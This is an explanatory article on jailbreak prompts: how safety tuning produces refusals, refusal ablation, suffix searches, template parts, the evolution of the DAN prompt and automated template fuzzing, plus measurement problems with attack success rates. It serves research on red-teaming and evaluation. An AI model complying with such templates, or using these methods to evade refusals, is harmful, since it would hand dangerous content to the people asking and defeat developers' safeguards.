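# Jailbreak prompts against language models: red-team prompts, reusable templates and how well built-in safety resists them

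## What a jailbreak prompt is and how success is measured

A jailbreak prompt is an input that makes a language model answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The attacker changes only the input text, not the model's weights, which are the numbers that determine how it responds. People began sharing such prompts on social media soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, and researchers and developers now use them to test how well safety training works. Some prompts read as ordinary persuasion, some as elaborate fiction and some as gibberish. Published success rates range from almost zero to 100%, partly because prompts and models differ and partly because researchers measure success in different ways.

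### How a model comes to refuse

Developers make a chat model in stages. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes pretraining as feeding a network billions or trillions of examples, from which it gradually learns patterns. A language model learns to predict the next piece of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of knowledge but doesn't reliably answer questions. It may respond to a question with more questions, since lists of questions are also common on the internet. In instruction tuning, developers train the model further on requests paired with good responses, until it treats what a user types as something to act on.

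Pretraining text includes descriptions of fraud, malware and poisons, and a model tuned only to be helpful will help with those too. Safety tuning is further training that teaches the model to refuse such requests. Developers may train it on harmful requests paired with refusals. They may also use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate the model's responses and the training makes highly rated kinds of response more likely. In practice, the stages of training often overlap.

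A refusal is therefore a learned response like any other, and a model that refuses usually still has the knowledge to answer. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed the refusals from Llama 3 models and found that their scores on multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology barely changed. So a jailbreak prompt only has to make an answer more likely than a refusal.

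Developers can also add external safeguards, which are separate filters or classifiers that check what goes into the model or what comes out. Built-in safety is the resistance that comes from the model's own weights. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024), a widely used collection of harmful requests and tests, separates model-level defences, which alter the model itself, from system-level defences such as filters. GPT-5, for instance, is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access.

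Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can run it without a filter, so any refusal then comes from the model itself. When an attack on a commercial service fails, an outsider often cannot tell whether the model refused or a filter blocked the attack. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), who tested seven models from four companies through the companies' own interfaces in *AI Security Leaderboard*, note that providers of hosted models usually add layers of defence beyond safety training.

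### Changing the input and changing the weights

Jailbreak prompts work at inference time, while the finished model is producing a response, whereas other attacks alter the model. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) calls attacks that change only the text "input-space attacks" and those that change the network's weights or its internal activity as it runs "model tampering". *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for tampering, includes fine-tuning on collections of harmful answers and fine-tuning on harmless data, which can weaken refusals by accident. Another method, refusal ablation, needs no training. The attacker finds a direction in the network's internal activity that is associated with refusing, and edits the weights so that they can no longer produce activity in that direction. Tampering requires access to the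 weights, or at least to a fine-tuning service, while a jailbreak prompt only requires a way to send the model text.

Tampering of this kind produces an unaligned model, meaning one without working safety tuning. A model that was never safety-tuned is also unaligned. Neither requires a jailbreak prompt, because there is no refusal to overcome. A direct request (asking the harmful question plainly, without disguise or argument) is usually enough.

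The Llama 3 models that Dombrowski and colleagues tested typically complied with fewer than 5% of plain questions about biological weapons before tampering and up to 95% afterwards, as scored by an automated judge. In *How Fragile Is Safety Alignment at Frontier Scale?* (2026), a model with 320 billion parameters refused 546 of 799 prompts before it was edited and none afterwards. The edited model complied with 537 of those 546. *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026) reports a success rate of 82.5% on HarmBench requests for a publicly available model with its refusals removed, against 14.5% for the original. However, a raw base model may ramble instead of answering, and *Understanding the Effects of Safety Unalignment on Large Language Models* (2026) cautions that fewer refusals are necessary but not sufficient for harmful capability.

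Some released models come close to this condition without any tampering. Maddula (2026), in *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, gave five small models 300 harmful requests in plain English and counted a reply as a success if it gave actionable help. Mistral 7B complied with 91% of the requests. Llama 3.1 8B complied with 10 of 2,100 prompts, which consisted of the same 300 requests and six altered versions of each. Maddula does not describe how the developers tuned either model, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Disguising the requests hurt the attacker on Mistral 7B, which misunderstood nearly 97% of them when they were encoded in Base64, a format that turns text into a string of letters and digits. If a model already answers direct requests, an elaborate attack can gain little and may lower the success rate. An attack's success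 rate is therefore hard to interpret without the rate for direct requests.

### Three kinds of input

Suppose a developer has trained a toy model to refuse one harmless thing, instructions for cooking breakfast. The model declines the direct request "How do I make pancakes?"

A red-team prompt is an input that someone writes to elicit one particular harm. (Red teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its weak points.) The prompt may be a direct request or a dialogue that leads up to one. With a pancake recipe standing in for the harmful content, the writer might mention a school breakfast on Saturday, ask what usually goes into batter, ask why batter needs to rest, and only then ask for quantities. Because the whole dialogue is about pancakes, the writer would have to compose another one to get a waffle recipe.

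A jailbreak template is reusable text with a slot for a request. It can be written T(g), where g is the request and T is the text around it. For the toy model, T might be a paragraph that sets up a stage play about a retired cook, then the slot, then an instruction to write the cook's reply. The request in the slot can change from pancakes to waffles while the rest stays the same. Real templates often have more parts. Timm and colleagues build theirs from a "core strategy", which carries the request, and optional additions such as a persona, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question.

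An optimised suffix is a string, found by computer search, that the attacker adds to the end of a request. The toy model would receive "How do I make pancakes?" followed by perhaps twenty tokens, or word fragments, of apparent nonsense. The search usually looks for a suffix that makes the model begin its reply by agreeing. It starts from filler text, measures how likely the model is to begin that way, tries substitutions, keeps one that raises the likelihood, and repeats. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran a well-known search of this type for 250 rounds with a batch of 512 candidates.

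A suffix that works for pancakes may do nothing for waffles. To find one that serves for both, the search scores every candidate on several requests at once. *LARGO* (2025), a method that searches in the model's internal representation and then turns the result into readable text, uses batches of ten. For a batch of B requests, the search tries to make this average small:

L(s) = (1/B) × [ℓ(g₁, s) + ℓ(g₂, s) + … + ℓ(g_B, s)]

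Here ℓ(gᵢ, s) is small when the model, given request gᵢ followed by suffix s, is likely to begin with the agreeing reply. According to *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), the standard search for a reusable suffix over n requests takes as much computation as n separate searches.

Attacks also differ in whether the attacker fixes the wording in advance (static) or changes it based on the target's responses or internals (dynamic). Most templates are static. A suffix search is dynamic while it runs, but the attacker can then append the finished string to any number of requests.

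In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) put all of these into one notation. An attack is a transformation τ that turns a base prompt P into a new prompt τ(P). The direct request is the special case τ(P) = P. Because it leaves the prompt unchanged, it is the natural baseline for any comparison.

Datasets use "red-team prompt" in different senses, so a success rate for such prompts is hard to interpret without looking at the prompts themselves. For *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) drew on a large red-teaming collection of dialogue transcripts, which they had to adapt into standalone prompts. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) uses the RedTeam-2K collection as a source of plain harmful questions. Mazeika and colleagues apply "red teaming" to any method of designing test cases that elicit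 a behaviour, including optimised suffixes. The dataset behind *The Art of the Jailbreak* (2026) avoids this ambiguity by pairing each "Simple Harmful Prompt" with a "Jailbreaking Prompt" derived from it.

### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate, or ASR. Take n harmful requests, run the attack once on each, and have a judge (a person or a model) read each response. Let J(gᵢ, yᵢ) be 1 if the judge counts response yᵢ as a harmful answer to request gᵢ, and 0 if not. Then

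ASR = (1/n) × [J(g₁, y₁) + J(g₂, y₂) + … + J(gₙ, yₙ)]

This is a share of requests. Chouldechova and colleagues stress that the name misleads, since it suggests the share of attacks that worked, while published figures generally give the share of goals that the attacker reached. The two come apart as soon as the attacker has more than one try. Suppose a tester puts ten forbidden breakfast recipes to the toy model, numbered 1 to 10, through three different templates:

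| Template | Recipes the model gave | ASR |
|---|---|---|
| Stage play | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 40% |
| Exam paper | 3, 4, 5 | 30% |
| Translation exercise | 5, 6, 7 | 30% |
| At least one of the three | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7 | 70% |

No template succeeds more than 40% of the time, but an attacker who tries all three gets seven recipes. The average over all thirty attempts is 33%. A researcher could correctly report any of these figures as the ASR. Wei and colleagues, who counted any on-topic answer as a success, report two of these measures. Their best single attack on GPT-4 succeeded on 94% of 32 requests, and for every request at least one of 28 attacks succeeded. For Claude v1.3 the figures were 84% and 100%.

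Repeating a single prompt has a similar effect, because models usually generate text with some randomness. If each try succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that when p is 1%, 90 tries raise this chance to about 60%. Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that reported success rates of 89% for one attack and 31% for another, but the first result was selected from 392 responses per request and the second was based on only one.

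The judge can move the figure just as far. Say the stage-play template drew four real recipes, three refusals, and three replies that fit neither description: one repeats the question, one wanders into the history of the frying pan, and one gives a recipe for tomato sauce. A judge that asks for a usable answer reports 40%. A judge that looks for stock phrases of refusal, and counts everything else as a success, reports 70%. (Mistral 7B did produce a tomato sauce recipe in Maddula's tests, in reply to an encoded request about attacking a database.)

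Nguyen and colleagues measured how much the success rate of real attacks depends on the scoring method. They translated 50 harmful requests into Scots Gaelic, Hmong, Zulu and Guarani, sent them to three models, translated the replies back into English and counted the best result across the four languages. Keyword matching, which checks for refusal phrases, gave a success rate of 96.0%. A language model that scored each reply for refusal, specificity and convincingness, with a threshold of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, gave 2.7%. Of the 50 replies they read from one of the models, 31 had only translated the request back into English. A judge that gives a lower success rate than another for one attack may give a higher one for a different attack. In the same experiments, a fine-tuned classifier gave the translation attack 62.7%, compared with the language model's 2.7%, but gave a science-fiction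 template zero, compared with the language model's 37.3%.

Specialist classifiers also give different results. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) used two classifiers to label the responses of 42 models modified to remove refusals, excluding any responses that were still refusals. Depending on the model, one classifier labelled 48.1% to 88.8% of the remaining responses harmful, and the other 15.8% to 75.9%. Mazeika and colleagues found that an attack success rate based on phrase matching could change by up to 30% depending on how many tokens the model generated.

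Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the distortion. Let α be the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly passes. On average,

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

If an attack works on 10% of requests and a lenient judge has a true-positive rate of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20%, the measured success rate is 0.09 + 0.18, or 27%, and two thirds of the reported successes are mistakes. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) includes false-positive rates among its measures for this reason. A judge can also undercount successes. Timm and colleagues checked their automated judge against human labels on 600 responses and found that it counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the real successes. If those rates held for every attack, one that never failed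 would score about 76%.

Finally, the choice of requests can inflate the attack success rate (ASR). *JailbreakRadar* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 attacks on nine models using 160 forbidden questions. Chouldechova and colleagues found that the list included questions that no usage policy, reasonably read, would forbid, such as one asking for tips on adult dating apps. Even without an attack, the questions on the list were counted as successes between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Answering a harmless question is not a safety failure, and an ASR computed on such a list includes successes that the attack did not cause.

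### Universal across requests, or across models

A universal jailbreak is a technique that works across most requests in a harm area. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, likens such attacks to master keys and contrasts them with jailbreaks made for a single instance. Timm and colleagues call an attack universal for a given model if it succeeds on at least 75% of the requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons or cyberattacks, which is 54 out of 72. Their judge misses many real successes, so the actual success rate needed to qualify is higher than 75%.

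An attack transfers if it was built on one model and also works on another, which is separate from whether it works across requests. Transfer matters a great deal for optimised suffixes because many of the searches for them need the target's weights, which commercial developers keep private. The attacker then has to find the suffix on an open-weight model and hope that it transfers. A suffix that does transfer may still work for only one request.

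A template that works well on one model can fail completely on another. Wei and colleagues tested AIM, a role-play template popular on a website for sharing jailbreaks, on the same 32 requests against three models. It succeeded on 97% of the requests with GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3. Evidence suggested that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically to refuse harmful role play, and the training was strong enough that Claude refused even a harmless control question placed inside a role-play template.

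## Hand-written red-team prompts against plain and safety-trained models, 2022

A few months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, Anthropic paid 324 people in the United States to attack its language models by hand. They made 38,961 attempts on models of three sizes, with and without safety tuning. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues compared the results in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) and released the transcripts. Wei and colleagues later drew on these transcripts to test GPT-4 and Claude.

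### The attackers, the models and the scores

Most of the attackers came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The workers held conversations, usually of one to four turns, with an AI assistant and tried to make it "behave badly". They chose their own topics, and nobody told them what counted as harmful. After each turn they saw two replies and picked the worse one, which gave them two chances per turn. Anthropic assigned the models at random and didn't tell the workers which one they were talking to.

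About 50 people produced roughly 80% of the attacks. Some saved time by repeatedly asking for an insulting term, changing only the target and the term's first letter. Although such a question has slots to fill, it is a direct request rather than a jailbreak template, because it contains no text that works against a refusal.

Anthropic made four kinds of model, each in sizes of 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters. Two kinds used a preference model, a separate network that scores how harmless a reply is. Anthropic trained the preference model on the workers' choices between pairs of replies from attacks on the largest "prompted" model.

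| Kind of model | What Anthropic did | Attacks | Harmlessness score as size grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Showed the model one sample conversation, so that it would reply like an assistant | 5,152 | Flat |
| Prompted | Showed it 14 samples of a helpful, honest and harmless assistant | 21,957 | Flat |
| Rejection sampling | Drew 16 replies from the prompted model and kept the two with the best scores | 3,981 | Flat, at a high level |
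| Human feedback | Trained the prompted model to write replies that score well | 7,871 | Rises |

Only the last kind is safety-tuned in the full sense. Rejection sampling doesn't change the weights of the model that writes the replies. It uses a second model to choose among those replies, so it is closer to an external safeguard.

Ganguli and colleagues measured success in two ways. Workers rated each of their attacks from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful), and the preference model scored every reply, with the researchers keeping the worst score from each conversation. The workers' ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, and about 35% of attacks counted as successes. About 70% of attacks targeted plain and prompted models, so the 35% figure mostly describes models without safety tuning.

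### How success changed with size

By the harmlessness score, models trained with human feedback became harder to attack as they grew, and the largest one matched the models that used rejection sampling. The scores of the other three kinds changed little with size. The prompted models did no better than the plain ones, although the same prompt had reduced toxic output in Anthropic's earlier tests. Those tests used a fixed set of texts, while the crowdworkers could read a reply and try another approach.

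By the workers' own ratings, rejection sampling was also the hardest to attack, and the prompt again made no visible difference. But the ratings showed no clear trend with size for any kind of model, including the one trained with human feedback.

The paper's best-known finding, that models trained with human feedback get harder to attack as they grow, therefore comes from only one of the two measures. That measure is also the less independent one, because Anthropic trained these models to raise the same score it then used to grade them. Anthropic acknowledges this overlap in a footnote. It also trained each model against a preference model of the same size, so some of the improvement with size may be due to the larger preference models.

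The workers' ratings don't have this problem, but they are subjective. Three reviewers reread 1,000 of the attacks and rated them on the same scale. Agreement among the reviewers and the original attacker was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers reduced the ratings to success or failure, with 3 as the threshold. Random disagreement is a weak explanation for the missing trend because it should largely average out over the 2,300 to 3,100 attacks on each size of model trained with human feedback. The main results also held when Ganguli and colleagues adjusted for each worker's skill, the harmfulness of the worker's stated aim and the recruitment site.

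A model can also score well on harmlessness by giving evasive answers with little content. The rejection-sampling models tended to do this, and none of the measures in this comparison penalised evasiveness.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, and their success rates are almost useless for judging a 2026 model. The models were small and weak by current standards, and the most common attacks sought discriminatory or hateful language rather than dangerous instructions. Nobody in the dataset asked for malicious code. When workers asked how to make a bomb or an illegal drug, the researchers couldn't be sure the workers knew enough to judge the answer.

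The finding about prompting is more durable, since it shows that a defence can pass a fixed test and still fail against people who adapt. The study also shows that safety tuning can improve the average reply without removing the worst ones, as the models trained with human feedback still produced some very harmful replies. The crowd workers missed some of these models' weaknesses. Anthropic's staff found informally that such a model would play a malevolent character when asked and write offensive text in that role, but the released dataset contains no attack of this type.

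### A language model that writes the questions

The crowdworkers alone cost Anthropic at least $60,000, or about $1.50 per attack. Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind had tried a cheaper method earlier in 2022 (*Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*). One language model wrote test questions, a second model (the target) answered them, and a classifier picked out the harmful answers.

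The target was a chatbot based on Gopher, a model with 280 billion parameters. It had a hand-written prompt to make it behave like an assistant, but no safety tuning to bypass, so the questions tested how often a conversation goes wrong and were not jailbreak prompts.

In the simplest version, Gopher itself continued a numbered list of questions to ask someone. It produced half a million different questions, and 3.7% of them drew a reply that the classifier judged offensive, which came to 18,444 replies. Perez and colleagues then used these failures to write harder questions in three ways:

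1. They put some of the successful questions into the prompt as examples.
2. They fine-tuned the question writer on the successful questions.
3. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the question writer whenever the target's reply was offensive.

Reinforcement learning raised the success rate above 40% in its most aggressive setting. But 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible", because asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible worked well and training reinforced it. We learn less about a model from a 40% success rate on variations of one question than from a 3.7% rate on half a million varied ones. A milder setting produced questions about as varied and effective as the 2,598 that paid human attackers had written for an earlier project.

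Human-written and automated questions exposed different faults. Of the human-written questions, 36% were themselves offensive, compared with 2.3% of those from the simplest automated method. The automated questions also exposed problems that had little to do with provocation. In 1,709 replies, the chatbot repeated at least 13 consecutive words from its training data. When Perez and colleagues generated 100,000 questions about phone numbers, 3,206 replies contained a phone number, and some of those numbers belonged to real people.

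### What a hand-written prompt adds to the request

A person who writes an attack by hand can use techniques beyond a direct request. The pancake dialogue used false context (the school breakfast) and gradual escalation (the harmless questions about batter), and its writer could have added persuasion, such as praise for the model's cooking. The people interviewed for *Summon a demon and bind it*, a 2025 study of how red-teamers work, all described adjusting their writing style to make the output they wanted more likely. One wrote formally and with correct spelling, like a professor instructing a student.

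Perez and colleagues had one model provoke the Gopher chatbot for up to eight turns, in 4,000 dialogues for each method. The share of offensive replies tended to rise as the dialogue went on, and a reply was more likely to be offensive if all the earlier ones had been. The second effect may be partly due to selection, since a dialogue with several offensive replies probably has an unusually provocative questioner. Attackers still use several turns, and the 2026 tests by Timm and colleagues include scripted follow-up questions.

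The most detailed evidence on persuasion comes from the University of Pennsylvania. In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) asked three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash) how to make six regulated substances. For each of seven principles of persuasion from social psychology, they wrote a persuasive prompt and a control prompt of similar length and tone. They ran every combination of model, substance and prompt 500 times, for a total of 126,000 conversations.

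A language model graded the replies as no compliance, partial compliance (some of the chemistry, without key quantities or temperatures) or full compliance. Dolan (2026), in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails*, reports that human raters checked 70 of the conversations. Persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Dolan describes these rates as compliance "in some capacity", so they appear to include partial answers.

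| Principle | What the persuasive prompt adds | Control | With persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous expert makes the request | 25% | 35% |
| Commitment | The model first answers an easier, related request | 47% | 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 19% | 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favour done for the model | 24% | 31% |
| Scarcity | A deadline | 54% | 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that many others ask the same thing | 57% | 76% |
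| Unity | A relative makes the request | 23% | 45% |

Compliance rose in all 21 combinations of model and principle, and the rise was statistically significant in 19. In one case, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *How Basic Persuasion Can Bypass AI Safeguards*, attributing a request about a steroid to the listener's sister instead of a stranger raised Claude Haiku 4.5's compliance from 6% to 66%.

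Compliance with the seven control prompts ranged from 19% to 57%, although all seven were tested on the same models and covered the same substances. That gap is wider than the average effect of persuasion. Some of the controls already contained false context. In the published example for social proof, both versions present the request as ordinary university coursework, and the persuasive version only adds that students commonly look for different approaches. In the example for commitment, the control is just the question. If that example is typical, a direct request succeeded 47% of the time, and four of the seven persuasive prompts did worse. The measured benefit of persuasion is relative to a similar prompt without it, so persuasive prompts do not always do better than a direct request.

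Meincke and colleagues used a pilot to select substances for which the models sometimes refused and sometimes complied. This makes an effect easier to detect, but the rates are not representative of requests that models refuse firmly, such as those about biological weapons.

*Call Me A Jerk* (2025), an earlier experiment by the same group, found a larger effect on an older model, GPT-4o mini. Persuasion raised compliance with requests to insult the user or explain how to make a regulated anaesthetic from 33.4% to 72.1% over 28,000 conversations. The two experiments used different requests, so the smaller effect in 2026 doesn't reliably show how much models have improved. But the researchers told Dolan that newer models sometimes detect a persuasion tactic, and that compliance then drops sharply. For a deadline to work as a tactic, they had to hide it in a list of dull technical details.

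### How instructions shape the attacks

Anthropic gave its crowdworkers very open-ended instructions, and different instructions might have led them to other harms. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (November 2026), Feffer, Qian and colleagues reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that their instructions differed in thirteen ways, including length, how narrowly they named a risk, and whether they defined harm. They then rewrote the instructions from five exercises with human attackers, including Anthropic's, to cover three areas of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions.

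The attackers in this experiment were all language models, so its results are only indirect evidence about human red-teamers. A small open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, followed each version to write 100 prompts, which the researchers sent to five open-weight targets. The prompts failed as first written, and an existing method for generating persuasive prompts also failed on these targets. Feffer and colleagues then used a program that repeatedly revised each prompt, making the attacks dynamic instead of static. An automated judge scored the replies from 1 to 10 and counted 6 or more as a success.

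Of the 22,500 attacks, 20,812 produced usable results. Instructions that named only a broad area of harm succeeded 18.3% of the time on average, compared with 16.1% for a narrower area and 17.3% for one specific harm within it. The gap was wider for physical harm on the largest target, GLM-5.2, where broad instructions succeeded 13.9% of the time and the two more specific kinds about 5%, probably because naming a severe harm made a refusal more likely.

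Short instructions (18.0%) and long ones (19.2%) did better than those of medium length (14.9%). Instructions with worked examples had a higher rate than those without (21.7% against 14.4%), while instructions that defined harm had a lower rate than those that didn't (15.1% against 18.7%). The last two comparisons are weak because the examples and definitions came with the original instructions. There were only five of those, and any other difference between them could explain the results.

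The researchers assigned the area of harm themselves, so the evidence for its influence is better. In their statistical model, a typical change of area shifted the odds of a successful attack by a factor of 1.24, nearly as much as the 1.31 for a typical change of target model. A model can therefore look safer or more dangerous depending on which kind of harm a red-team exercise covers.

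## "Do Anything Now" and the reusable jailbreak template

Anthropic's crowdworkers wrote each attack for one conversation, but many of the people who attacked ChatGPT published their prompts for others to reuse. In December 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out, a 22-year-old college student posted a prompt on Reddit that asked the chatbot to play DAN, a character who could "do anything now" and didn't have to follow OpenAI's rules. Anyone could copy the text and ask DAN a question that ChatGPT would normally refuse to answer.

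### How DAN changed

According to The Washington Post's *Meet ChatGPT's evil twin, DAN* (2023), the student, Walker, drew on a Reddit forum where users showed each other how to make ChatGPT imitate a computer terminal or a teenage "mean girl". He told Business Insider that the forum was full of people deliberately making "evil" versions of the chatbot.

Within days, some users found that the prompt had stopped working. ChatGPT refused certain questions even as DAN, and reminders to stay in character didn't help. Users reworded the prompt until it worked again and posted the new versions as DAN 2.0, DAN 3.0 and so on. By February 2023, asking ChatGPT to pretend was no longer enough, so DAN 5.0, which appeared on 4 February, added a game in which the character started with 35 tokens, lost four for every refusal and would cease to exist at zero. Users couldn't carry out this threat, but many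 reported that it worked. Luis Ceze, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, explained to The Washington Post that the model was only predicting text, and that a plausible reply to a threat is a frightened, obedient one.

DAN 6.0 and a version called "Simple DAN" followed on 7 February. Vice reported that OpenAI then appeared to add more filters. When Vice's journalists tried the prompt, ChatGPT took on the role but still declined when asked for the worst word DAN knew.

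OpenAI declined to comment to either publication, so the evidence that it patched particular versions of the prompt is circumstantial. It was updating the model weekly at the time, and any update could have broken a prompt by accident. But the company did train on known attacks. Willison (2023) quotes a description of the method, in which one chatbot attacks another and the developers add the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data.

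### A year of shared prompts

For *Do Anything Now*, Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) collected 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt websites and in public datasets between December 2022 and December 2023. They identified 1,405 as jailbreak prompts, relying mostly on users' own tags. Of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreak prompts, 632 did so only once, while 28 kept revising theirs for more than 100 days. The jailbreak prompts averaged 555 tokens, about one and a half times the length of ordinary shared prompts, but longer ones were not reliably more successful.

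The researchers grouped the prompts by similarity of wording and found 131 families, 11 of which had at least nine members. The earliest and most widely spread family contains the original DAN and its close variants. Prompts in another large family are about twice as long and combine several devices, including claiming that the model is in a special developer mode and demanding that it invent an answer if it doesn't know one. Other families use a fictional world, or two characters, the second of whom always contradicts the first.

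For the main experiment, Shen and colleagues took five templates from each of the 11 large families. GPT-4 wrote 390 questions, 30 for each of 13 areas that OpenAI's usage policy restricted. The researchers tried every question five times with each of the 55 templates, 107,250 attempts in total, and also asked each question without a template. A reply counted as a success if it answered the question, but not if it only described the topic in general terms.

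Some of the 13 areas are hardly dangerous. Without any template, GPT-3.5 answered 96.7% of the questions about political lobbying and most of those about legal and financial matters. The last two columns below therefore average only the results for illegal activity, hate speech, malware, physical harm and fraud.

| Model | Direct request | Average template | Best template | Direct request, five harmful areas | Average template, five harmful areas |
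|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | 41.0% | 68.5% | 99.8% | 7.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 44.2% | 68.5% | 99.9% | 10.8% | 54.3% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 52.8% | 55.5% | 91.0% | 28.1% | 46.3% |
| ChatGLM (Zhipu AI) | 59.7% | 68.1% | 97.3% | 32.7% | 55.5% |
| Vicuna (LMSYS) | 47.7% | 65.6% | 95.0% | 26.7% | 58.7% |
| Dolly (Databricks) | 85.7% | 87.0% | 93.9% | 86.4% | 87.0% |

Dolly had no training from human feedback and was close to an unaligned model. In the five harmful areas it answered 86.4% of direct requests, and the average template added less than one percentage point, compared with more than 50 points on GPT-3.5. Vicuna had no training from human feedback either, but its developers had fine-tuned it on conversations with ChatGPT, and it seems to have learned to refuse some requests that way.

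Safety tuning helped a lot against direct requests, less against the average template, and almost not at all against the best one. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 even did worse than Dolly against the best template, though Dolly was a small model and some attacks on it probably failed because it answered poorly, not because it refused. The researchers identified the best template only after seeing the results, but they tried each template 1,950 times, so luck explains little of its lead. An attacker wouldn't have needed much luck to find a good template either, because 15 of the 55 succeeded more than 95% of the time on GPT-3.5. Five did so on both OpenAI models, and the oldest of those five had been online for more than 240 days.

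A template can also make a model less likely to comply. On the lobbying questions, the average template lowered GPT-3.5's compliance rate from 96.7% to 89.6%. In one case, the model refused to write campaign emails because the character it was playing had a different purpose.

### The parts of a template

Timm and colleagues assembled templates from 67 techniques for their 2026 tests and sorted the techniques by function. The right-hand column below applies their scheme to the toy model that refuses to give breakfast recipes.

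| Part | Techniques | Job | Breakfast example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the request | A cookery manual with a missing recipe for the model to fill in |
| Augmentation | 21 | Makes compliance more likely without carrying the request | A retired cook as the model's persona |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the text | The request as a picture instead of typed words |
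| Follow-up | 6 | Continues after the first reply | A fixed message asking for more detail |

The core strategy is the only part that can work alone. It usually gives the model a task other than answering a question. One such strategy presents an excerpt from an invented technical manual with gaps in a later chapter. The earlier chapters set the subject and tone, and the harmful request becomes the missing text.

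Augmentations supply context, such as personas, appeals to false authority, instructions not to refuse, and invented earlier turns in which the model appears to have already complied. Users can invent these turns because developer interfaces often let them supply the conversation history, including the model's replies.

A transformation may put the request into a form that appeared less often in the model's safety training. It can also make the request unintelligible, as Base64 did for Mistral 7B. Timm and colleagues never used more than one transformation at a time. The attacker might follow up by asking the model to elaborate, or to state its reservations and then argue against them. The attack remains static because the follow-up is scripted.

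In these terms, DAN consists mostly of augmentation. The request appears in plain words, with an instruction to answer in character. The persona, the supposed freedom from rules and the token game are meant to make a refusal less likely. The reminder to stay in character is a follow-up. Such a template sets the model's training to follow instructions against its training to refuse, as Wei and colleagues explained in 2023.

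Because the parts are separate, a small stock of them produces a huge number of templates. With one of 23 core strategies, any selection of the 21 augmentations, at most one of 17 transformations and at most one of 6 follow-ups, the number of combinations is

23 × 2²¹ × 18 × 7 ≈ 6.1 billion

Many of these combinations make no sense, but Timm and colleagues put the number of valid ones at more than 100 million.

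### Rewriting templates automatically

Reddit users revised DAN by hand. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, automated the process by adapting fuzzing, a software-testing method that feeds a program many altered inputs to see which ones break it. They started with 77 human-written templates that had circulated online. In each round, their system picks a template and has a language model shorten, expand or rephrase it, blend it with another template, or write a new one in a similar style. The system then inserts a harmful question, sends the prompt to the target model and keeps the new template if a classifier labels the reply harmful. It favours templates that have led to successful ones, but limits how long it keeps building on the descendants of any one template.

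The researchers chose 100 questions for which none of the 77 original templates worked on GPT-3.5 or Llama 2 7B, so the starting success rate was 0%. With up to 500 queries per question, the system found a working template for about 97 of the questions on GPT-3.5 and 90 on Llama 2. It needed an average of about 225 queries per question on GPT-3.5 and 345 on Llama 2, at a cost of five or six US cents per question.

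These totals depend heavily on the classifier, because the search for each question stops at the first reply the classifier judges harmful. In a validation test, it wrongly labelled 2.7% of harmless replies as harmful. At that rate, a search would stop by mistake after about 37 queries on average. The real searches ran much longer, so the error rate was evidently lower in practice, but some of the successes may still be classifier errors.

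A second experiment is less exposed to this problem because it scored each new template on all 100 questions. The best template succeeded on 89.2% of them with GPT-3.5 and 57.8% with Llama 2. At least one of the top five succeeded on 93.1% and 85.0%, respectively. These templates had an advantage because they were selected using the same questions that produced their scores. Yu and colleagues therefore tested whether templates transferred to 100 new questions and other models. Taken together, the top five templates from a search on three models succeeded on more than 80% of the questions for several targets, including Claude 1 and Llama 2 70B, but did much worse on Google's Gemini.

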